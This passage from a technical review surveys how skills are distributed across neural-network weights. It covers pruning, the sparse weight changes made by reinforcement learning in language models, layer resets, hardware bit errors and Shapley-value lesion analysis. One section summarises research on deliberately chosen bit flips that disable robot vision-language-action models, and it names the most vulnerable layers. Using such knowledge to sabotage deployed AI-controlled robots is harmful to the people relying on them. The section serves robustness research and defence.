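(*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) had shuffled and redrawn starting weights in a similar way for supervised networks.)

In fully connected agents, shuffling the starting weights usually made little difference, but shuffling the mask made performance drop after far less pruning. In convolutional agents, the starting weights mattered more.

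The mask matters partly because it removes inputs the agent doesn't need. In one task, the agent collected coins on a grid while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. Pruning removed every connection from the inputs for enemy positions that the enemies could never reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, it kept the inputs for enemy bullets only where they were about to hit. In the grid task, a fully connected network that received only the surviving inputs learned as quickly as one that received every input. Pruning was heaviest in that task's first layer because many inputs were useless, but the layer still had to pass on the useful ones.

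The starting weights can also bias layer comparisons of this kind. Standard initialization methods give smaller weights to layers with more inputs. If the experimenter ranks all the network's weights together by size and removes the smallest, those layers lose more weights from the start. Vischer and colleagues found that this bias could be strong, and changed the starting scales to reduce it.

Vischer and colleagues also trained agents to copy an expert instead of learning from reward. Those agents could lose more of their weights before performance dropped. The researchers conclude that an agent learning from reward needs extra weights to explore and to cope with data that changes as it learns. The final behaviour is similar in both cases, so the number of weights an agent needs to learn a skill from reward is a poor guide to how many it needs to perform it.

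### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Lottery-ticket research has since moved to language models, where reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, and those that had were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Training on example answers from other sources left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

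They then went back to the starting model and repeated the training, but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to move. The new model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the original run, and the two models' weights were nearly identical. The similarity is not very surprising, because the frozen weights would have ended up almost where they started anyway. Reinforcement learning can therefore work by adjusting a minority of the weights, though the model still uses the rest.

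The count depends on rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the weight. Neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01 and about 0.0005 apart near 0.1. Rounding can erase a change smaller than the gap. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that standard training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, in which tiny changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded copy.

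Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test that allows for these gaps. In their set of models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. When they trained with larger steps, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its group. By this test, reinforcement learning changed no weights in either of the two models studied, which had 14 billion and 32 billion weights. The share of changed weights therefore ranges from zero to nearly two thirds, depending on the model and the definition. The more reliable finding is that most individual changes are very small.

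### Keeping or undoing the changes

A more direct test is to undo some of the changes and see how much worse the model performs. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model by reinforcement learning and another on example solutions, then reset a random half of each model's weights to their values from before training. The reinforcement-learning model's average score on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9%, while the other model's fell only from 29.3% to 28.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes few unnecessary changes, while training on examples makes many.

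Undoing the training changes to a random half of the weights is harsher than halving every change, because it also adds noise. If training moved a weight by Δ, the test leaves a change of either 0 or Δ, which is ½Δ plus or minus ½Δ. Over the whole network, this is the same as halving every change and adding random noise with the same total length as the halved changes. The noise may account for some of the lost score. Because the weights were chosen at random, the test also can't show whether some changes matter more than others.

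Other experiments suggest that a very small part of the change can be enough. The change to each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial gains in reasoning from the strongest pattern alone, which amounts to 1% or less of the full update. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) restricts training from the start, so that the whole update often fits in less than a kilobyte. Large models trained this way by reinforcement learning often came close to the results of full training. Smaller models and models trained by methods other than reinforcement learning did worse. A kilobyte is far too little to contain the ability to solve mathematics problems, so most of that ability must already have been in the model.

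This matters for defining competence, because a language-model agent could also be measured against the model just before reinforcement learning. Its competence would then be the improvement that the small weight changes produced, but the agent needs the unchanged weights too.

The improvement also probably doesn't belong to particular weights. Zhu and colleagues found that separate training runs from the same model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. They then rotated or reordered the weights in two layers of a model in ways that preserved what the model computes. When they trained this altered model, the weights that changed in those two layers overlapped only at chance level with the weights changed in a run from the original model, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. Two models that behave identically can therefore learn the same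 thing by changing different weights.

The same study directly challenges the idea that damage reveals where a skill is stored. Earlier work had identified *principal weights*, the ones that contribute most to the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, and had shown that altering them sharply reduces a model's reasoning ability. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding partly explains this, because principal weights tend to be large and small changes to large weights are rounded away. But Zhu and colleagues also trained models in which only some of the weights could change. Training only the principal weights, which made up half the total, gave the slowest progress of the options they tried. Training the other weights together with the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training. Although the model depends heavily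 on its principal weights, most of its gains from reinforcement learning seem to have come from changes to other weights.

Comparisons between layers suggest something similar, although they don't fully agree. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most of the changed weights in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found an even spread. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) adds the changes to one block of layers at a time and measures the effect on reasoning. Changes to the bottom and top layers had little effect, even though reinforcement learning had changed those layers considerably more than training from a teacher had. A large change to a layer is therefore not good evidence that the layer contributed much to what the model learned.

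## Which layers are most sensitive

Experimenters can use re-initialisation to compare a network's layers. They reset one layer at a time, either to its starting weights or to new random ones, and measure performance after each reset.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced this test for image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They call a layer *critical* if resetting it seriously harms performance and *ambient* if resetting it does almost no harm.

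### Starting weights and fresh random weights

Resetting a layer to its starting weights removes only what training changed in that layer. Resetting it to new random weights also removes the starting values, to which the other layers have adapted.

A network can depend on a layer that has learned nothing. Suppose training never changes the first layer. Its random weights mix the inputs in an arbitrary way, and the second layer learns to use that particular mixture. Resetting the first layer to its starting weights has no effect, because it still has those weights. New random weights mix the inputs differently, so the second layer receives signals it can't use and performance collapses.

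The simplest network that Zhang and colleagues tested had three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. They then replaced the trained weights in one layer at a time. Fresh random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but resetting a layer to its starting weights did serious harm only in the first layer. How far a layer's weights had moved during training showed no obvious relation to the harm done by the reset. The later layers tolerated resets better in wider networks, though this effect was weaker on the harder task of classifying small colour photographs.

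The pattern changed in ResNets, whose layers are grouped into blocks. Most blocks add their output to their input, so the next block receives x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone. If f(x) is small compared with x, even fresh random weights inside the block do little harm. Critical layers were spread through these networks, whereas in the simpler ones they were near the input. In a 152-layer ResNet trained on the small photographs, resetting one block to its starting weights raised the error rate from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much harder set of images, it rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. (Both averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the input doesn't pass through unchanged.)

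A network may not tolerate having all its ambient layers reset together, even if it tolerates a reset of each one alone. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, resetting every layer above the first at once clearly damaged performance, although each of those layers was ambient on its own. Resetting alternate layers did much less harm.

*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports a similar split in speech-recognition networks between ambient layers, which tolerate having their weights reset, and critical layers, which do not. Resetting a layer to its starting weights did slightly less harm than giving it new random ones, but the pattern across layers was much the same. Larger models had more ambient layers, and the two types became distinct only later in training.

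### Robot arms that reach for a target

Dai and colleagues applied the test to policies trained with PPO on two simulated robot arms. The Fetch agent controls the gripper's movement directly and has to reach a target on a table. The Jaco agent sets the speeds of six joints, and its target can be anywhere in a three-dimensional region, which makes the task harder. For each arm, they trained agents with and without *domain randomisation*, which here meant constantly changing the colours and textures in the scene, and with and without joint readings. They then reset the layers of the best agent from each of the eight combinations.

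The later layers needed little training. They still worked when reset to weights saved after a few epochs, although their weights had kept changing long afterwards. An epoch was 4,096 steps of experience, and training ran for up to 5,000 epochs. In the Fetch agents, even the output layer worked with its original random weights. The layers before it had evidently learned to produce outputs that this random layer turned into suitable movements. By contrast, the fully connected layer after the convolutional layers needed at least the first epoch of training in every agent.

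Agents trained with domain randomisation tolerated resets to early saved weights less well, which suggests that their layers kept learning something useful for longer. Joint readings had the clearest effect in the randomised Jaco agents. The fully connected layer took especially long to train in agents that received the readings. The readings join the image signals in this layer, but Dai and colleagues attribute the delay to the difficulty of the task. Without the readings, every layer mattered and the agent kept improving for much longer than the others. Even the best agent without readings failed about 20% of the time before any reset.

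There was only one agent of each kind, so some of these differences may be between individual agents rather than between kinds. Saved weights also show only roughly when a layer learned something. In some of Zhang's ResNets, resetting a layer to its weights from after the first epoch did more harm than resetting it to its starting weights, so a layer can get worse before it improves.

The most informative result concerns the LSTM layer, which serves as the agent's memory. Nearly all the agents tolerated a reset of this layer to its starting weights. That doesn't prove they made no use of memory, so Dai and colleagues tested this by holding the layer's hidden state constant at its average value. The table shows the share of targets reached, averaged over all the training runs.

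| Agent | Normal | Hidden state held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, no randomisation, no joint readings | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch, no randomisation, joint readings | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch, randomisation, no joint readings | 98% | 66% |
| Fetch, randomisation, joint readings | 100% | 84% |
| Jaco, no randomisation, no joint readings | 99.5% | 92% |
| Jaco, no randomisation, joint readings | 99.5% | 94% |
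| Jaco, randomisation, no joint readings | 65% | 42% |
| Jaco, randomisation, joint readings | 99% | 75% |

The agents trained with randomisation relied heavily on memory, but the memory layer hardly needed training. A recurrent layer with random weights retains some information about earlier frames, and the trained layers around it can learn to use that information. So if a policy works after a layer is reset, it doesn't need what training changed in that layer, but it may still use the layer.

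### How much retraining a layer needs

A layer can also be ranked by how long the network takes to recover after losing it. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, measured this for a practical reason. If two organisations each hold some of a model's layers, neither can run it alone, but one of them might train a replacement for the missing part. The researchers gave one layer fresh random weights, retrained the network, and calculated

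retraining cost = (steps needed to regain the original performance) / (steps first needed to reach it).

A cost of 1 means that the surviving layers gave no head start over training from scratch.

They also tested A3C, a close relative of A2C, on 44 Atari games, retraining either the whole network or only the reset layer. The paper's text and tables seem to disagree about which procedure gave which A3C results, so the table below labels the procedures A and B. The figures are medians over ten training runs.

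| Layer given random weights | Number of weights | Cost, procedure A | Cost, procedure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 8,192 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Second convolutional | 32,768 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Third convolutional | 36,864 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected | 1,179,648 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Policy head | 9,216 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Value head | 512 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Replacing the first layer required the most retraining, although that layer holds less than 1% of the weights. The fully connected layer holds 93% of them, but replacing it required about a third as much retraining under procedure A and two thirds as much under procedure B. Martic and colleagues suggest that new weights in the first layer make the signals in every later layer wrong, which may also misdirect the updates to those layers during retraining.

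Retraining time can be well above zero even when a reset leaves the agent's competence intact. The value head only predicts return, so resetting it changes none of the agent's actions, yet recovery took 11% or 25% of the original training time. One reason is that a reset value head misdirects the policy's updates until it relearns its predictions. Another is that recovery meant matching the best performance from any point in training, which the final network may not have reached even before the reset.

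The layers' order of sensitivity almost disappeared in Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. Only the three convolutional layers were tested. Rainbow learns from a stored record of its last million steps of play. When agents lost this record along with the first, second or third layer, retraining the whole network took 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 respectively. When they kept the record, the figures fell to 0.52, 0.39 and 0.39. Much of the retraining apparently needed to replace a layer was therefore needed to collect good experience again with a damaged policy. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its training images stay the same whatever happens to its weights.

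IMPALA, trained on 28 levels of the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, showed no clear order either. Its convolutional layers are arranged in residual blocks, as in a ResNet. The cost of retraining the whole network was 0.44 for a convolutional layer with 432 weights and 0.49 for a fully connected layer with 3.5 million. The five training runs differed so much that this gap means little. If competence were spread evenly over the weights, the cost of replacing the larger layer should have been thousands of times higher.

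### Random errors in stored weights

Hardware faults can flip bits in a policy's stored weights. These faults can come from a manufacturing defect, a stray particle or a low supply voltage. According to *BERRY* (2023), the errors caused by low voltage stay in the same places on a given chip but vary randomly from one chip to another. They therefore perturb the weights for the whole episode.

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, put random bit errors into one layer at a time of a simulated drone's policy. The last fully connected layer was the most vulnerable, and the first two convolutional layers were the most tolerant. The network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and was trained with Double DQN. It chose among 25 actions from a camera image, and its score was the average distance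 the drone flew before a collision.

The early layers' tolerance of weight errors has been attributed to *masking*. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, and the max-pooling step after each of the first two layers keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image. Both can discard a wrong value before it spreads. Masking can only be part of the explanation, because max-pooling discards values that are too small but passes on those that are too large. No layer follows the last one to correct its errors. If the units feeding into it are ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, a weight that is far too large can only raise the estimated value of its action, and the drone may then choose that action in almost every frame.

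The number format also affected how well the policy tolerated errors. Wan's group stored the same weights in three 16-bit formats, and the drone flew equally well with each until errors appeared. One format could represent values up to about 16 and another up to about 1,024, although the weights needed only the narrower range. The widest format was the most fragile, because a single bit flip could turn a small weight into a very large one.

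In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) later tested drones that shared one policy, trained with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. They too report that a layer's tolerance for errors depends on its type, its position and the range of its values. The shared policy tolerated errors better than a policy trained on a single drone, which they attribute to the shared policy's wider experience.

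How long an error lasts can matter as much as where it occurs. In a simple grid task in the 2021 study, an error that affected a single step had almost no effect on success, because later actions made up for it, while an error that stayed in memory did much more harm. This helps interpret *CREATE* (2026), which tested hardware errors in systems where a language model makes plans and a separate controller carries them out. The controller tolerated far more errors than the planner, which the paper attributes to how often the controller runs. The controller can correct a bad move at the next step, whereas a bad plan may last much longer. That advantage should shrink if the damage is permanent, since the controller would then make its mistakes at every step.

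*CREATE* also cites the planner's structure as a cause of its sensitivity. A few signals inside the language model are far larger than the rest, and a normalisation step rescales all the signals together, so one corrupted value can distort many others. In one example, a single fault raised the average used in this step from 5.36 to 9.93.

### Robots built on vision-language models

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues damaged several vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so they are not strictly reinforcement-learning policies. The damage is comparable, but the measure is the share of tasks completed instead of return.

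Random bit flips did almost no harm. In one set of simulated tasks, the OpenVLA model succeeded 88% of the time when intact and about 90% with 300 random bits flipped. When the flips were chosen to do harm, one to five were enough to reduce success to zero in models that output their actions directly. Models that build up each movement through a series of small corrections needed roughly 100 to 300 such flips before they failed completely.

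The worst damage was concentrated in a few layers, whose location depended on the model's design. In the direct models, it was in an early layer of the language model and, in one version, also in the *action head*, the small network that outputs the movement. In π0, which has a separate *action expert* for generating movements, most of the harmful flips were in the expert's last layer. Gao and colleagues accurately describe all of these as action-generating layers, but in the direct models the same language-model layers also process the instruction, so the result doesn't identify a separate module for movement in those models. According to the paper, the search covered only the transformer that generates the actions, so it can't show that this part is more fragile than, for example, the image encoder.

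Better evidence comes from protecting a layer and then searching for the most harmful flips in the rest of the model. In OpenVLA, protecting the early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept success at 60% after 100 chosen flips. Protecting a random 3% of the weights instead left success at only 10% after three flips, which shows that the early layer was a weak point. In π0, however, protecting 14% of the action expert did not prevent failure, because damage to other weights was just as harmful. The most harmful flips can be concentrated in one layer even when many other layers are fragile.

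The researchers also changed 100 selected weights in a related model that controlled a real arm. The model then completed none of 20 attempts to put a block in a bowl, compared with 14 when intact and 16 with 100 random changes. Of the selected weights, 99 were in the final layer, which outputs the movement, while the random changes were spread over the network. Separating the effect of the layer from the effect of the particular weights selected would require a comparison with random changes in that same layer.

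A success rate of zero also doesn't show which part of the skill was lost. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) altered the signals inside such models instead of the weights. They recorded signals during one task and fed them into the action expert of π0.5, a newer version of π0, while the robot faced a different scene. In 99.6% of episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the first task. They conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. A robot with a damaged expert might therefore still have the right goal but be unable to carry it out.

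### Which differences remain

The table lists the most sensitive part found in each experiment except the Atari noise test by Such and colleagues, which damaged only convolutional weights.

| Study | Task | Network and training | Damage | Most sensitive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Fully connected, labelled images | Reset to starting weights | First layer |
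| Zhang and colleagues | Photographs | ResNets, labelled images | Reset to starting weights | Spread through the network |
| Dai and colleagues | Reaching with an arm | Convolutional with LSTM, PPO | Reset to starting or saved weights | Layers before the LSTM, in most agents |
| Martic and colleagues | Atari | Convolutional, A3C | Random reset, then retraining | First convolutional layer |
| Martic and colleagues | Atari | Convolutional, Rainbow | Random reset, then retraining | Little difference between the three layers tested |
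| Martic and colleagues | DeepMind Lab | Residual with LSTM, IMPALA | Random reset, then retraining | No clear order |
| Wan and colleagues | Drone flight | Convolutional, Double DQN | Random bit errors | Last layer |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated arm tasks | Direct-output models, imitation | Chosen bit errors | Early language-model layer, plus the action head in one model |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated arm tasks | π0, imitation | Chosen bit errors | Last layer of the action expert |

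Layer size doesn't explain the results. In A3C, replacing one of the smallest layers reduced performance the most, and in IMPALA, a more than 8,000-fold difference in layer size made no clear difference to how much performance fell.

In the reset experiments, early layers tend to be the most sensitive in networks where each layer replaces the signal from the one before. This tendency is strong in the digit classifier and A3C, present in most of the robot-arm agents, and weak in Rainbow. It mostly disappears in residual networks, where the original signal can bypass a damaged block. The pattern may therefore depend more on how damage spreads through a network than on how much each layer has learned.

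Random bit errors gave the opposite order of sensitivity in the drone, even though its network resembles the Atari ones. A reset replaces everything a layer has learned with weights of ordinary size, whereas a few bit errors leave nearly all the learned weights in place but make some of them extremely large. A policy may depend on what an early layer has learned and still tolerate a few extreme values there, if later steps filter them out. None of these studies applied both kinds of damage to the same policy, so the contrast could also be due to the task or the training method.

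None of them controls for weight scale. Resets have this problem too, even though they involve no choice of noise size. Rescaling a ReLU layer by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, divides its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the policy's actions. If that layer is then reset to its starting weights, the next layer receives a signal one tenth as strong as it would after the same reset in the original network. The same reset can therefore do different amounts of damage to two policies that acted identically beforehand.

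The robot-arm agents trained with domain randomisation ended up with larger weights in the second convolutional layer, so resetting that layer to its starting weights probably weakens the signal more than it does in the other agents. Some of their greater sensitivity may come from this weaker signal, and the rest from losing what the layer had learned. Rescaling the starting weights to the size of the trained ones before each reset would help separate the two effects.

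## Removing units and connections, singly and together

A *lesion* silences one unit, a group of units or a single connection, so it can be much more precise than resetting a layer, which damages hundreds of units at once. The experimenter then observes what the agent can no longer do. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what animals and patients lose when it is damaged.

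If a single lesion causes a large drop in performance, the rest of the network, as it stands, can't do the task without the removed part. A small drop is much weaker evidence about the part's role, because another part may do the same job.

### Silencing groups of units

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They trained its policy five times from scratch, divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of units, and silenced one group at a time. Silencing a group shifted the robot's movement in a consistent direction, whatever the wire's shape, and only a few shifts were large. They sorted the groups into six types by the shifts they caused, and every type appeared in at least four of the five trainings. They conclude that functions have particular locations in the network, as they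 do in the brain's motor cortex.

A simpler explanation is that a group of units that is usually active adds a fairly constant amount to the output, so silencing it removes that amount for every image. Silencing ten groups that affect two outputs, sideways movement and rotation, will shift the actions in a few recurring directions even if the groups have no distinct functions. The study also measured changes in actions rather than return, so it doesn't show which groups the robot needed.

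Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, measured return. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the predecessor of TD3, to train one agent for each of three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. The policies had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers silenced a block of neighbouring units, covering between 5% and 90% of one layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time.

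Silencing larger blocks of units did more damage on average, but the effect depended on the task and the layer. In the first layer, the balancing agent generally tolerated the loss of up to half the units, while both swing-up agents got steadily worse. In the second layer, silencing even small blocks badly impaired the two agents with a cart, while the pendulum agent performed almost as well as before until more than a third of the units were silenced. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart.

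That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the three skills belong to three separately trained networks. Balancing may also be easy enough to need fewer units of any kind. Damaging one agent that can do all three tasks would be a better test. The choice of units also mattered. In the cart swing-up task, silencing units 100 to 119 of the first layer made the agent fail, while silencing most other blocks of that size left the return near normal. Silencing some blocks of 30% even raised the return in the swing-up tasks.

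How an agent fails can be more informative than its return. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), a simulated rodent used a spinning jump to reach an orb. Silencing 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the jump. Silencing units in the network's core, which comes before the policy layers, left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the orb. Counting only missed orbs would not have distinguished these failures.

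Silencing every active unit in a layer cannot show where an agent's skill is stored. It blocks everything the layer passes on, so an agent that relies on what it sees would fail wherever its skill was stored. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. In one version of Pong, only one to three of the 64 units in the next layer were active, and silencing them reduced the score to −21, the level of random play. The same happened in ordinary agents, in which all 64 units were active. The test does show whether an agent uses what it sees. In Freeway, holding the joystick up earns about 65% of the best score without any visual processing, and some of Norton's Freeway agents did not depend on their active units.

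The damage from a group lesion also need not be proportional to the group's size. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and identifies 59 channels whose activity represents its planned moves. Silencing all of them cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Silencing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, whereas a proportional cut would have been about 36%. The extra five points are roughly twice the stated measurement error, and they are what we would expect if the channels depend on one another, so that losing some leaves the others with less to contribute. When components instead back one another up, the first losses do little harm and later ones do a lot.

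### Two toy networks

Two invented networks show how removing one part at a time can mislead. In the first, units A and B are interchangeable, and the policy works if it has either. In the second, unit H would make the agent freeze, but connection K suppresses it. The table gives the score for each combination of parts.

| Parts left in place | Network with A and B | Network with H and K |
|---|---|---|
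| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Only A, or only H | 100 | 0 |
| Only B, or only K | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 100 |

Removing either A or B alone does no damage, so both look useless. Removing K, the brake, alone destroys the policy, so it looks vital. Removing H, the harmful unit, alone changes nothing, so it looks idle.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a team, takes every combination into account. Imagine building the network by adding its parts one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in score when it is added:

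φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_R [v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R))].

Here n is the number of parts, R runs over all n! orders of the parts, S_i(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in order R, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S remain.

Whichever of A and B comes first adds 100 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 50. If H comes before K, it lowers the score by 100 and K then raises it by 100. If K comes first, neither changes anything. Averaged over the orders, H has a value of −50 and K has a value of +50.

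The values add up to the score of the intact network minus the score with every part removed. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable parts get equal values, so ten interchangeable units would each get a tenth of the total. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares such units to the string players in an orchestra, who each matter little but are indispensable together.

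A and K both have an average value of 50, so the average can't distinguish a spare from a brake. A further calculation can, by taking the joint value of two parts and subtracting the value each has when the other is missing. For A and B, this gives 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, which indicates redundancy. For H and K, it gives 0 − (−100) − 0 = +100, which indicates that the effect of one depends on the presence of the other.

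Real networks have too many possible removal orders to test them all. Even 19 parts can be removed in about 10¹⁷ orders. Experimenters therefore draw orders at random, remove the parts one by one in each order, and record how the score changes at every step. The average change from removing a part is an unbiased estimate of that part's Shapley value.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

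In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied both methods to every neuron and connection in one game-playing network. They chose a small network so that they could trace how each surprising result came about.

The agent plays Space Invaders, in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network, which the researchers left undamaged, compresses each screen image to six numbers. The numbers from two frames feed the controller's 12 input neurons. The controller has 51 connections and 19 neurons, including six outputs, one for each action. Its wiring and weights came from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts weights and adds or removes neurons and connections.

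The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. On the competence scale, with random play as 0 and the human score as 1, that is only 0.13. Feeding the network noise or shuffling its weights lowered the score to between 129 and 175, so it had still learned something.

For each single lesion, the researchers ran 512 trials of 16 games. For the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions, and played 16 games with each. The table compares the two methods. (Input neurons have negative numbers, and 0→0 is the connection from neuron 0 back to itself.)

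| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost no damage | Highest of all neurons |
| Connection 0→0 | Most damage of any part | Highest of all connections |
| Neuron −4 | Not identified as harmful | Negative |
| Connection −4→0 | Almost no effect | Strongly negative |
| Neurons 4 and −5 | Play improved | Not identified as harmful |

Removing neuron 0 removes all 11 of its connections, including 0→0, so cutting 0→0 alone was far worse than cutting all 11 together.

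Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that the agent keeps doing nothing and scores badly. Cutting −4→0 as well removes the excitation, and the agent plays normally again. Like the toy network, this one has a harmful part and a brake, but here the harmful part is a connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the arrangement is wasteful, since evolution could have deleted the harmful connection instead of adding another to cancel it.

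Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery a *paradoxical lesion effect*. Researchers first saw it in cats, where a second brain lesion partly or completely reversed the deficit from an earlier one. One theory is that the first lesion frees a competing region from inhibition and the second silences that region. The Space Invaders network shows that such recovery can happen with fixed weights, without healing or relearning.

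The mechanism explains the ranking of the connections better than the ranking of the neurons. In the experiments on whole neurons, the self-connection was removed only along with neuron 0, so neuron 0 was never active without its brake. Its high Shapley value must have some other cause. Perhaps the option of doing nothing helped networks that had already lost other neurons, but the study doesn't test this. The connection and neuron results also differ for neuron 4. Cutting its input from neuron −1 did considerable harm, but removing the whole neuron improved play.

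Fakhar and Hilgetag also tested whether another measurement would support the single-lesion ranking. They calculated how much each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, which seems to confirm the ranking. But the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Two measurements based on the same single lesions can therefore agree without showing what happens when several parts are missing.

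The study was partly a response to an experiment that disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time. The study recommends using single lesions to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map functions.

### From evolved agents to brains

The method began with small evolved agents much like this one. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues gave each part of an agent's controller a contribution value, choosing the values that best predicted the effects of multiple lesions. These predictions were significantly better than those from single lesions. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues based the method on the Shapley value and named it multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via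 the Shapley value* (2006) extended it to food-foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

Biologists can rarely produce every combination of lesions, so Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, trained a statistical model on the available combinations to predict the results of the missing ones. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, they had data on 31 of the 256 possible combinations. The ASE pair contributed most to finding attractive chemicals, while the ASH pair's contribution was negative.

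Other experiments show, however, that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. A negative Shapley value means that a part lowers the score on the task the experimenter chose, and the same part may be essential in another task. A unit that slows a walking robot on flat ground could keep it upright on ice.

Researchers still use the method on brains. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas and estimates how much each contributes to movement.

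### Cost at scale

A thorough analysis of a large policy would take a great many episodes. The Humanoid network has 512 hidden units. Estimating their Shapley values with 1,000 orderings of the units and 100 episodes for each damaged network would take about 51 million episodes. That is roughly 500 times as many as Lehman and colleagues used per policy at each noise size.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced the computation enough to analyse 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Their algorithm stops removing filters in a given order once the network's accuracy is negligible. It also concentrates further samples on filters that might still belong among the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing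 20 random filters had no effect.

Stopping early can give wrong estimates if one lesion can reverse the effect of another. In the toy network with H and K, suppose the algorithm removes K first. The score falls to zero and the algorithm stops, so it never measures the score's return to 100 when H is also removed. The estimate for H then becomes 0 instead of −50, and the harmful unit looks idle again. Stopping early in the Space Invaders network could hide the harm done by −4→0 in the same way.

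Another way to reduce computation is to treat larger pieces of a network as single parts. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative subnetworks, or *experts*, in each of its 32 layers. Estimating the values of all 256 experts took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single important expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the least useful expert slightly raised accuracy, possibly because the model sometimes routed inputs to it that another expert would have handled better.

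Training also affects how concentrated the contributions are. Dixit and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with and without a penalty on large weights, then removed the 40 most important of their 200 hidden neurons. Accuracy fell to chance in the networks trained with the penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without it. The penalty had concentrated the contributions in fewer neurons.

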